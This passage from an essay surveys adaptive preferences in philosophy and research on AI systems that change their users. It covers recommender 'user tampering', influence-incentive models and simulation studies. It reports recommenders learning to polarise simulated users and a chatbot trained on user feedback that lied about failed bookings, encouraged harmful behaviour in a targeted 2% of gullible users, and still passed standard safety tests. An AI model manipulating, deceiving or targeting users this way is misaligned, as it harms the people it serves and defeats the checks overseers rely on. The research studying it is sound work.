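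Accurate information can also lower a person's expectations. The system lowered Ana's by repeatedly telling her that many people manage with less than she has, which is true. An operator can't observe what people would want if they knew everything. The best available substitute is to inform them and then ask, but if the system that gets credit for their answers also chooses what they read, it can raise its score by choosing information that makes them easier to satisfy.

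Sidgwick himself gave up the formula because he thought some desires would survive full information and still be irrational. John Rawls later imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Parfit adds that the man knows he could do important work in mathematics instead, and uses the case to cast doubt on informed-desire theories in general. A committed subjectivist can accept that counting grass is best for this man, but that is harder to accept if he took it up because a company that sells equipment for counting grass had trained him to love it.

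### Authentic satisfaction

The two grass-counters differ in how they came to want what they want. L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), builds this difference into a theory of well-being, partly in response to Sen. For Sumner, a person's welfare is her authentic happiness, meaning satisfaction with her life that is both informed and autonomous. It is autonomous only if she judges her life by her own standards, not ones she owes to indoctrination or manipulation. He treats people's reports about their lives as authoritative unless there is evidence that their satisfaction is uninformed or not autonomous.

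Whether a system could also shape this standpoint depends on the test for autonomy. If Ana only has to endorse her standards on reflection, a thorough enough change will pass the test, because it will also have produced the endorsement. If the test concerns where her standards came from, nothing the system later does to her attitudes can change the answer. The historical test is therefore much more secure, but it is hard to state, because everyone's standards come partly from parents, teachers and advertisers, and a friend who talks Ana into liking opera has changed her without manipulating her.

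One way to draw the line is to exclude covert influence, which can work only while the person is unaware of it. The fox could hardly go on thinking that the grapes were sour if he realised why he thought so, whereas Ana can know that her friend made her an opera lover and still love opera. The reminders about people who manage with less are a borderline case, because if she realised what they were for, she might feel annoyed or might still agree with them.

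The authenticity condition also has a consequence that is hard to believe. If the villagers' contentment doesn't count because it comes from oppression, then someone who destroyed it and gave them nothing in return would not have harmed them. Nussbaum opens her chapter with a passage from Rabindranath Tagore, whose narrator says that a woman who can't change the rules of her life may suffer less if she doesn't notice their injustice. Sumner could discount such contentment instead of ignoring it, but he would then have to say by how much.

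### Existing wants and created ones

On preference-affecting views, it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but not good in itself to create new preferences and satisfy those. The idea is modelled on a position in population ethics, associated with Jan Narveson, that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people. The result is appealing in the case of the supplied addict. His morning desires exist only because of the first injection, so fulfilling them does not count in favour of the injection, and his wish not to be an addict counts against it. The Brand-New Life would also be worse for you, because it frustrates the wants you have and satisfies only wants created by the pill.

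The strictest version counts only preferences that a person will have whatever anyone does. That goes too far. If Parfit addicted you to a drug and then withheld it, your desperate need for it would not count either. Defenders can make an exception for created preferences that go unsatisfied. They have more trouble with ordinary growth, because their view implies that learning to love an unfamiliar cuisine doesn't benefit you. They might answer that you already wanted to enjoy your meals, and that the new cuisine helps satisfy that more general want. But Ana already wants to be happy, and if that want counts, lowering her standards would help satisfy it too.

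A system can tamper with this standard over time if the operator keeps updating the record of Ana's wants, even though it cannot change what she wanted yesterday. Suppose that $e$ in her earlier score, $S = 5 + c - e$, is the standard to which she holds her life, and that the system lowers it by one point a month, from 6 to 2, while $c$ stays at 4. Her score by her original standard stays at 3 throughout. But if the operator scores her each month by the standard she held at the end of the previous month, she reaches 7 in the fifth month, only a month later than if the operator had used her current standard.

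The operator could keep the original standard permanently, but then the target would leave out everything that Ana later learns to care about for good reasons of her own. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions this among the difficulties of aligning an AI system with one person's preferences, because it is unclear what alignment with that person means once her preferences change.

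### Adaptation that does people good

A person can be better off when her attitudes change and her circumstances do not. Parfit mentions drugs after which patients say their sensations are the same but they no longer dislike them. He thinks we would regard these drugs as effective painkillers, and few patients would complain that the doctor had only changed their attitude.

Disability is a more contested example, because many people assume that it makes life worse and many disabled people disagree. *Disability, rationality, and justice* sets out the dilemma. Dismissing their testimony as mere adaptation would be a serious injustice to people whom others already ignore too often, but accepting every report of satisfaction could leave real mistreatment unnoticed. A man who has lost the use of his legs and built a life he enjoys may be right that it is a good one. The town library still needs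 a ramp, even if he says he no longer minds being unable to enter.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) reports that philosophers disagree about what makes adaptive preferences a problem. It describes Dale Dorsey's view that they are a red herring, because whatever is wrong with them is never the adaptation itself. That fits these examples, since the patient and the man in the wheelchair have adapted as much as the fox or Ana. The clearest difference is in what else was possible. Nobody could restore the man's legs, so he gave up nothing he could have had by adapting, while the ramp and a better job for Ana were expensive but available.

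Some changes go so deep that the person has no settled standpoint from which to judge them. Philosophers call an experience transformative if someone can learn what it is like only by having it, and if it also changes her central preferences and goals. The encyclopedia article *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example. Terlazzo (2018) uses such experiences in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* to argue that the same adaptive preference can be both good and bad for the person who has it, depending on the time from which one looks at it.

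Suppose a girl wants to be an engineer but lives where women may not train as one. She marries young and comes to love running a large household. At fifty she would gain little from a place at an engineering college, because running the household is now what she cares about and is good at. In this sense her adaptive preference is good for her. But at fifteen she stood to gain more from the training, which would also have transformed her and which she would have come to love too. Terlazzo argues that both judgements can be true, and that they hold on all the most widely defended accounts of well-being. Someone still has to compare two lives that would have made her two different women, which is the *King Lear* problem on a larger scale.

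Her distinction explains why it can be wrong to change a person and also wrong to change her back. Restoring Ana's old ambitions without finding her a better job would only make her unhappy. The distinction also shows that a satisfaction score comes too late to guide the choice. Ana gives her rating after she has changed, but a system decides what to do to her beforehand, when it should compare the person she would become with the other people she could still become.

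Four people might each report a 7: a woman who has just found a better job, a man who has come to accept a spinal injury, a villager in Andhra Pradesh before the programme arrived, and Ana. If they all feel equally good, a hedonist may have to call them equally well off. Other subjectivists can tell them apart by asking what each of them used to want, what they know, who changed them and what else they could have had. A system that learns only from the reported number gets the same reward for all four, and Ana's 7 was the easiest to produce.

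## When does a learning system gain by changing its users?

Ana's score goes up when she wants less, whether or not she is better off. A learning system can produce that result by trying things and repeating what scores well, without a theory of well-being or a plan to manipulate her. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument about social media in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and repeated it in written evidence to the US Senate, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). He argued that recommenders trained to maximise clicks do so by gradually changing users until their choices are easier to predict, rather than by learning to provide suitable content. He added that people with extreme views and tastes are probably more predictable, so one would expect users to become more polarised even though the software is politically neutral.

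A learning system could gain if its users became more predictable. Suppose a feed offers politics and sport, and a user clicks on half of the items she sees of each kind. The system gets 0.5 clicks per recommendation whatever it shows her. If she turns into someone who clicks on 90% of political items and 10% of sport items, her average interest is the same, but the system can show her only politics and get 0.9 clicks per recommendation. Predictability isn't enough by itself, because if she lost interest in both subjects, she would be perfectly predictable but the system would get no clicks.

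Russell cited theoretical analysis and simulations, and said that the companies' secrecy prevented the large-scale experiments that could test the idea. His claim about what recommenders do therefore went beyond his evidence. Theory can only show when a system would gain by changing people, and several research groups have tried to work out exactly when that happens.

### Present, revealed and pursued

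Krueger and colleagues separate three questions that people often conflate when they talk about incentives. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to behave that way more often than chance, and otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

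If some types of user are harder to predict than others, a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks has an incentive to drive those users away. The incentive stays hidden if the algorithm learns only from its immediate score and not from how its choices affect who comes back. Even if the incentive is revealed, the system may not drive users away, because working out which recommendations do so may be too hard or because it may gain more by improving its predictions.

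A seemingly harmless change to the training method can reveal a hidden incentive to change users. In population-based training, engineers run several copies of a system side by side and periodically replace the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Even if each copy learns only from its immediate reward, one that happens to make its users easier to predict will score better later, and the procedure will duplicate it. Selection between copies has a longer horizon than the learning within each copy. Because the target hasn't changed, engineers who adopted the method only to get better results might not think to check whether the system treats its users differently.

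Hiding a system's incentive to change people is also different from giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. A recommender with neither incentive would still change some users, for example by showing them a good argument. Krueger and colleagues think such a system is often preferable to one that gains by stopping people from changing their minds.

### The path through the user

Researchers often check whether an incentive is present by drawing a causal influence diagram, which maps what depends on what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the system's decisions, circles for facts about the world, and diamonds for rewards. A solid arrow points from one item to another that depends on it. A dashed arrow into a square shows what information the system has when it decides.

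The simplest diagram of a recommender starts with a circle for the record of a user's recent clicks. A dashed arrow runs from it to a square for the next recommendation, because the system bases its choice on the record. Solid arrows run from the old record and the recommendation to a second circle for the updated record. Both records also have arrows to a diamond, because comparing them shows whether the user clicked. The same pattern repeats at every step.

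*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* uses an example of two students to show that this drawing leaves out users' interests. Both students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but she is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a circle at each step for the user's hidden interests, with an arrow to the next record of clicks. They also draw an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later interests, because what people read can change their interests.

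The completed diagram contains two kinds of route from a recommendation to a reward. With $A$ for the recommendation, $S$ for the record of clicks, $\theta^T$ for the hidden interests and $R$ for the reward, the shortest examples are

$$A_x \to S_{x+1} \to R_x$$

and

$$A_x \to \theta^T_{x+1} \to S_{x+2} \to R_{x+1}.$$

On the first route, which the designers intended, the user sees an item and clicks on it, and the system gets its reward. On the second route, the item changes her interests, which affects whether she clicks on the next item, and the reward arrives one step later.

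Under the general rule in *Agent Incentives* (2021), a system has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if the variable lies on a path from the system's decision to its reward, so that controlling the variable could be a way to increase the reward. In the paper's diagram of a recommender, only the user's clicks and her influenced opinions lie on such a path.

A path shows only that influence could matter, because the arrows don't show the direction or size of an effect. In the example of politics and sport, the diagram is the same whether the feed can turn the user into a keen follower of politics or can only bore her. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore say that the system has an instrumental goal to influence her interests in a certain way if the path exists and that influence would raise the system's expected reward.

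They then give two definitions of user tampering. It is *learnable* for a recommender if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests at some step. The recommender *exploits* it if there is at least one state $s_t$ in which

$$\pi(s_t) \neq \pi'(s_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy it actually learned, and $\pi'$ is the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. Tampering has to be learnable before a system can exploit it, but a system may never learn to exploit what is learnable.

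The second definition doesn't depend on the software's intent. Researchers can apply it in a simulation by switching off the effect on users and training again, although nobody can do that with real people. The definition also covers more than manipulation. For example, a recommender departs from $\pi'$ if it withholds a dull article about politics because the article might put the user off the subject for good. The definition can't distinguish considerate editing like this from propaganda, because in both cases the system chooses an item partly for its effect on the user.

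### Why this is not tampering with the reward function

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a recommender that makes its users easier to please is doing something different from reward function tampering. Reward function tampering occurs when a system changes how its reward function evaluates outcomes, for example by altering its own estimate of what the designers want so that a skipped video counts as much as a click. In their model, the recommender changes how likely the user is to click, while the reward for a click stays the same.

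On this account, the user is part of the system's environment, and her hidden interests help determine what follows each recommendation. The model's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, therefore depends on those interests, so user tampering is "transition tampering".

The distinction affects which remedies could work. Several proposed remedies for reward function tampering require that the hidden parameters have no effect on the next state. In a recommender, clicks would then carry no information about the user's interests, so the system couldn't learn what to recommend.

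One proposal from *Agent Incentives* does carry over, at least in principle. It is to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, instead of the clicks she actually makes. Changing her opinions (the second route in the diagram) would then not increase the reward, but showing her things she already wanted (the first route) still would.

But *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that designers commonly build the model from the past clicks of users who had already reacted to recommendations. If those users had reacted differently, the model would predict different clicks and the system would make different recommendations. On one plausible reading, the system is then still adapting its behaviour to how its recommendations influence people, even though the causal diagram has no arrow from their changed opinions to its reward.

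### Letting the judge change

Clicks are easy to count, but they leave out what the user herself thinks of being changed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model that includes her opinion at every stage. They start with the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition function $\mathcal{T}$ and a single reward function that scores each step. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, is

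$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle.$$

The new element $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in, and each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function now gives the next cognitive state as well as the next state of the world, so the system's action can affect both. The same action can score differently under the person's current reward function than under one she may have later.

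A cognitive state includes anything that affects how someone evaluates what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. In Ana's case, her circumstances $c$ belong to the state of the world and her expectations $e$ belong to her cognitive state $\theta$. Carroll and colleagues would prefer not to count every change of evaluation as a change in what someone wants. For example, someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants it, but her tastes are the same as before. But current methods of learning from human feedback can't reliably separate preferences from moods, biases and mistaken beliefs, so the model includes all of them. A result about "influence" in a DR-MDP may therefore concern a change in what someone wants, a lowered expectation or just more generous grading.

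Once the judge can change, the designer has to decide whose judgement to add up. The *real-time reward* objective takes each step's reward from the person as she is at that step:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H),$$

where $H$ is the horizon. This sounds fair, since she is the one living through that moment. It is also roughly what a recommender maximises if it adds up clicks over time, because only the present user can click. So this objective describes much the same system as the diagram by Kasirzadeh and Evans, with the user's changing judgement written into the reward instead of the environment. Carroll and colleagues compare it with seven alternatives, such as letting the person as she was at the start judge every step.

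Judging whether a system has influenced someone also requires an idea of how she would have developed without it. The definition here uses an inaction policy as the baseline, under which the system always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of her future cognitive states compared with inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it does this, so there is no incentive in this sense if even one optimal policy leaves her natural development unchanged.

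Doing nothing is hard to define for a news feed, which has to show something. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default in one example and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Carroll and colleagues' definition is also broader than the one based on paths through a diagram. For example, a system rewarded only for being unpredictable would do best by recommending items at random, which would probably change people's tastes. No path leads from those tastes to the reward, so the diagram shows no incentive to control them. Under their definition there is still an influence incentive, because successful optimisation changes the users.

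### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing him the theories immediately makes him a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. In his natural state, Bob hates the idea of seeing them, even if he were to become a believer, but once he believes them, he always wants to see them, even if he were to stop believing.

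| Who is judging | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

If the system leaves Bob alone throughout, it earns 10 points a step, or $10H$ in total. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, the first step costs 100 points, because Bob is still himself when he judges it. The believer judges every later step and gives it 100, so the total is

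$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200.$$

| Horizon | Always leave him alone | Always influence him |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Influence is the better of the two actions at horizons of three or more steps, and switching between them does no better at any of these horizons. A summary in the paper's appendix lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, but according to both the numbers and the paper's main text, it isn't optimal at one or two steps.

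How soon the system gains by influencing a user depends heavily on how enthusiastic believers are. If a believer gave 15 points a step instead of 100, the system would have to count at least 24 steps ahead for turning a user into a believer to be worthwhile. At 10 points or fewer, it would never be worthwhile.

Even if these numbers are right, a real-time reward of 100 points a step instead of 10 shows that Bob is better off as a believer only if the two Bobs use the same scale. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves. Letting Bob object more strongly the longer the horizon is would not help. If the natural Bob can raise his objection to outweigh the believer's future points, the believer can raise his own points in reply, and this can continue indefinitely.

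The problem with scales is harder to dismiss in the paper's second example, where the person prefers to be left alone in both cognitive states.

| Who is judging | Leave the person alone | Influence the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change | 5 | 0 |
| After the change | 25 | 20 |

Over three steps, a system that leaves this person alone earns 15 points, while one that uses influence twice and then stops earns $0 + 20 + 25 = 45$. Maximising real-time reward therefore means using influence at every step but the last, although the person objects to it both before and after being changed. The changed person rates everything 20 points higher. If that reflects greater happiness, a hedonist might approve. If it reflects more generous grading, like the changes of scale that Fabian and others found in satisfaction surveys, the person is no better off despite the system's extra 30 points.

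An incentive to influence users isn't always sinister, however. Carroll and colleagues reuse the numbers from Bob's case for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch when an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised she is glad of them and would want them even when she is tired. Many people who object to what happens to Bob will be less sure about Diana, though she might reasonably ask to be left in peace. Because the two cases have the same numbers, no rule that uses only those numbers can permit one and forbid the other.

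### Lasting changes and long horizons

Bob's case depends on chosen numbers, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result (their Theorem 1) for a simple class of situations. The person has two possible cognitive states and starts in the first. Only a particular action, taken in a state of the world that the system can reach, moves her to the second, and she can never go back. There are finitely many states and actions, and nothing happens by chance.

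Suppose that after the user is changed, some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step than any policy could earn without ever changing her, and that the gap is larger than some positive number $\varepsilon$. Then, by the theorem, every policy that maximises real-time reward over a sufficiently long horizon changes her.

The reason is that the cost of the change is fixed while the benefit keeps growing. If changing someone costs $C$ points in total and then earns $\varepsilon$ more per step, it pays roughly once

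$$\varepsilon H > C.$$

Suppose a system loses 1,000 points by changing a user, then gains half a point per step afterward. It recovers the loss after 2,000 steps, which is 20 days for a feed that shows the user 100 items a day, with each item counted as one step.

The theorem does not cover Bob, because he recovers as soon as the system leaves him alone. The system still gains by influencing him, but this follows from the arithmetic of his case, not from the theorem. A permanent drop in Ana's expectations would fit the theorem much better. Her score is $S = 5 + c - e$, so whatever her circumstances, expecting a point less raises her score by a point. Even a system that had done everything possible for her circumstances would still gain by lowering her expectations, unless her score had already reached the top of the scale.

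The theorem doesn't specify how long a "sufficiently long" horizon is, and it could be longer than anyone uses the service. The theorem also assumes that distant rewards count in full, whereas many reinforcement learning systems discount them. If each step's reward counts for 1% less than the one before, a permanent benefit of half a point per step is worth at most 50 points in total. A system that had to give up 1,000 points to change its users would then never recover the loss, however long it ran.

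### A longer horizon can help or harm

Keeping a system as short-sighted as possible is not always safest. Carroll and colleagues show why by separating three effects of the horizon.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes 50 recommendations to win someone over to a cause, a system trained on episodes of ten recommendations can't do this in training, so it can't learn the whole strategy. The horizon also affects whether influence is worthwhile for the system. With a horizon of two steps, the system could already turn Bob into a believer, but the points it gained later would not make up for the first loss.

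The third effect goes the other way, because a longer horizon can include the later losses that influence causes. In the team's example, a clickbait headline gets more clicks at first than honest news, but it leaves the user disillusioned and less interested in later recommendations. Suppose, for illustration, that clickbait earns 3 points from a trusting user, honest news earns 2, and a user who has just been misled gives nothing to the next item. A system that counts only one step chooses clickbait. Over two steps, starting with clickbait earns 3 points in total, while two items of honest news earn 4.

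The best plan over exactly two steps is honest news followed by clickbait, which earns 5 because the disappointment comes after the last step counted. A system that replans at every step, always looking two steps ahead, avoids this. It plans to use clickbait next, but when it reaches that step it replans and chooses honest news. Carroll and colleagues find the same difference in their version of the example. They also report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that its test was successful.

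This is compatible with the point by Krueger and colleagues that a truly myopic system gains nothing by changing its users. The clickbait system gets its reward from the immediate click and never benefits from the user's disillusionment, which is a side effect, so it has no incentive to change her in their sense. But every optimal one-step policy does change her, so there is an influence incentive as Carroll and colleagues define it. Even when a short horizon stops a system from gaining by changing people, the system can still change them while it gains in some other way.

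A service may be able to influence its users in several ways, so removing the incentive for one may create an incentive for another. Carroll and colleagues imagine a company that lengthens the system's horizon to get rid of clickbait, but the longer horizon lets the system gain by forming addictive habits. Even a single kind of influence can become worthwhile as the horizon lengthens and then stop being worthwhile. In one of their examples, the system earns 1 point a step if it leaves the user alone. If it influences her, it loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each step. Influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not worthwhile from two to five, optimal from six to fifteen, and not worthwhile again from sixteen. A craze that wears off might follow this pattern. An engineer who tested only horizons of five and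 twenty steps would miss the problem.

It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted score and never plans ahead. If the score is the predicted length of the whole viewing session, which YouTube was using in 2016, it already includes what happens after this video. The company retrains the predictor on the resulting sessions and repeats the process. Carroll and colleagues show that this loop is equivalent to policy improvement, a standard reinforcement learning method. With accurate enough predictions, it converges on the best policy for the whole session. They suggest treating the longest period covered by any of a recommender's metrics as its effective horizon. By that standard, a system that ranks videos by whether viewers will return next month has a horizon of a month, even if its engineers describe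 it as choosing one video at a time. They add that prediction errors, changing audiences and filters for variety may weaken the effect in practice.

### From incentive to behaviour

These results describe the best policy for a given target. They don't show that a deployed system manipulates anyone, because a real system's policy may be far from the best. In Bob's case, the calculation assumes that the system already knows how he will change and how he will judge everything afterwards. A system that had to learn this by trial and error would lose 100 points the first time it tried to influence him. If it then went back to leaving Bob alone, the newly converted Bob would take off another 100. Influence earns a higher total than inaction only if the system persists for three steps in a row.

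A service with millions of users can learn more easily, because some of them will already be conspiracy theorists and the system can observe how well they respond. It would still have to find out which recommendations turn other people into conspiracy theorists, which requires long user histories and a way to separate its own effect from everything else in their lives. If a recommendation only slightly changes what someone wants next month, that change may be hard to distinguish from the effects of elections, new friends and job changes. By contrast, a better guess about what that person wants today brings in clicks immediately. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat it as an open empirical question whether today's recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

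## Do systems trained on simulated users learn to change them?

The easiest place to test whether a system learns to change its users is a simulation, where researchers write the rules by which the users change. Between 2020 and 2024, three teams trained systems on simulated users to see whether the systems would learn to exploit such rules. The systems were small even for their time, so the results are best read as early demonstrations that this can happen, and they are weak evidence of how often it happens in real services.

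### A bad guess that makes the next one easier

Krueger and colleagues began with a deliberately trivial task in which a program guesses two numbers at each step, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Both numbers vary randomly around zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But whenever the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero at the next step.

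Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the first number when it is free to vary. The second always has a variance of 1. A program that always guesses zero has an average loss of $\sigma^2 + 1$ per step. If it guesses just over 0.5 for the second number every time, its average loss after the first step is about

$$0 + (1 + 0.5^2) = 1.25.$$

The bad guess is therefore the better choice whenever $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25. A recommender would be doing much the same if it made a slightly worse prediction now to make the user more predictable later.

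The team calls this a unit test, a programming term for a small check on one piece of software. A program passes if it keeps guessing zero. Ordinary training passes because it adjusts each guess to reduce the current error, without taking into account that a bad guess makes the next step easier. Population-based training, which selects between copies of the program, often fails when the population is large, because a large population is more likely to include a copy that happens to guess too high. Frequent selection gives that copy more chances to spread.

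In another test, a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a whole point at the next step. A program that maximizes only its immediate score should therefore never cooperate, and it fails the test if it usually does. Population-based training again caused failures, even when selection happened after every step. One likely reason is that a copy that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so it tends to have a good score.

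Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed this test in 10 of 30 runs without any population, even though the researchers had set it to ignore all future rewards. They had to use unusual starting conditions to produce the failures, but the result shows that setting a system's horizon to one step doesn't guarantee that it will behave myopically.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the copies through separate environments. If a copy makes the next step easier, the benefit goes to whichever copy arrives next. This worked well in the unit tests. Q-learning passed every time, and population-based training behaved almost like ordinary training, although the copies still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were ten of them and selection happened at every step.

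The team then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender predicts what a reader will click and puts one article at the top. Seeing a topic at the top always increases that type of reader's interest in it, and readers who find the top article interesting visit more often. Readers therefore change no matter how the recommender learns, and after a few hundred steps the audience usually consists of a single type. The team tested whether population-based training would make the changes larger or faster.

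Over 20 runs with 20 copies each, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training did, changed the audience faster, and moved readers' interests sooner and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, it still changed readers more, but only above 60% accuracy. Below that level it changed them less, perhaps because a recommender has to predict fairly well before it can benefit from changing its audience. The results also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of readers and on making the audience change faster than individual interests.

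Context swapping did not work on the news site. The copies began with identical readerships, but these drifted apart, so a copy moved to a new readership made predictions suited to its old one. Swapping made ordinary training less effective and did little to reduce the drift under population-based training. A company that rotated its recommenders between groups of real users might have the same problem, since those groups would differ from the start.

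### Showing people the other side first

The simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* is closer to what Russell warned about. A recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It gets one point per click. It doesn't know the user's politics and sees only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked on. The five users start with these probabilities of clicking:

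| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans drew on research suggesting that people who see many posts from the other side can become more partisan. In their simulation, each article from the opposing side multiplies a user's probability of clicking on articles from their own side by a "polarisation factor" $p$. This is a random number with an average above 1, and the click probability can't rise above 0.75. The rule has no effect on the centrist.

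They trained the recommender with Q-learning because, on a problem this small, the method provably converges on the best policy. With left-wing users, the recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which they were now much more likely to click on. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped.

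The recommender just showed the centrist articles that suited his existing tastes. This is good evidence that it had learned when polarising users increases its reward, since a recommender that mixed sources regardless of the user would have done so for him too. It also used the same three phases on four users who were absent from training, two of them more extreme than any of the original five.

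The recommender's gain depends on $p$, and the paper's formal definition requires only that the average of $p$ be above 1. Suppose $p$ is always 1.1 and the user is on the strong left.

| What the recommender shows | Expected clicks out of 30 |
| --- | --- |
| Left-wing articles throughout | 12 |
| Ten random articles, then left-wing articles | about 13 |
| Four left-wing and three centrist articles, then seven right-wing, then sixteen left-wing | 14.6 |

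Seven right-wing articles are enough to raise his probability of clicking on left-wing ones from 0.40 to the limit of 0.75. If $p$ were 1.01, the same seven articles would raise it only to 0.43, and the last strategy would earn about 9.5 clicks, fewer than the recommender would get by leaving him as he was.

The middle row resembles a crude policy that Kasirzadeh and Evans used for comparison, which recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks with the source that has done best. It scored nearly as high as the trained recommender. They find this worrying because training kept arriving at the polarising policy even though a much less manipulative one was almost as good. But the crude policy also polarises people. About a third of its random articles come from the opposing side, which is why it can beat a recommender that knows the user's politics from the start and only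 shows him articles from his own side. This calculation assumes that the crude policy correctly identifies the user's side after ten articles. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a recommender could have scored as high without changing users' opinions.

Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on simulated users in 2022, mainly to test ways of removing the incentive.

### The two per cent

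*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used conversations instead of click probabilities. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that had already undergone safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the chatbot positive or negative feedback. The team trained the chatbot on this feedback, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

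The simulated users wanted support with a personal problem, help with booking a trip, advice about whether to try something harmful such as smoking, or answers to political questions. At first, all of them gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. For example, users who were tempted to return to drugs approved when the chatbot encouraged them, and within a few rounds of training it did so. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded, which they had no way to check. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

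Because it is unrealistic to assume that everyone who asks for support wants bad advice, the team made only 2% of users in that setting exploitable. The chatbot could read notes about each user, which described the 2% as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to give everyone else sensible advice. It could still tell the two groups apart when the notes no longer mentioned gullibility.

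Another language model measured harm by rating the chatbot's replies, for instance on whether they encouraged the user's harmful plan. The main result is therefore about what the chatbot tells people. Each conversation about a personal problem consisted of a single exchange, so the chatbot never got feedback from a user it had changed. It raised its score by pleasing users who already wanted encouragement, which is not user tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it.

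The conversations about trying something harmful come closer to changing users. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks when talking to undecided users, which led many more of them to go ahead. In the simulation, people who went ahead enjoyed the experience and could then rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. The team admits that this set-up is unrealistic. It also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but found little more harm than with one or two, possibly because training became unstable.

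Two safeguards helped only partly. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the harm, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk people out of their trips. Mixing in standard safety training data had little effect on the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the total. It did improve the chatbot's results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the chatbot look safer than it was.

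Those tests missed most of the harm. With 2% of users exploitable, the trained chatbot scored about the same on them as the original. Its written reasoning also gave little warning. When the researchers let it reason privately before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, although they had not used such reasoning in training.

### Did the researchers build in the answer?

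All these results depend on simulated users whom the researchers designed to be changeable or easy to exploit. Krueger and colleagues say that readers on their news site change "by construction". Such simulations can't show that a feed has the same power over real people, and the system gains less from changing users if its power over them is weaker. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), the simulated recommender is designed to get clicks while keeping users away from harmful content. Policies that planned for their own effects on users did steadily worse as the users became more resistant to change.

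Real people may also notice what is happening. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a user whose opinion settles between her original one and the one the system recommends if she always clicks, but returns to where it began if she gradually clicks less. The simulated left-wing users in the polarisation experiment could not resent being shown seven right-wing articles in a row, or close the app.

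*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) finds that a flattering chatbot can lead simulated users into false beliefs even when they revise their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. But the researchers programmed the chatbot to flatter, so the simulation doesn't show that a system would learn to do so.

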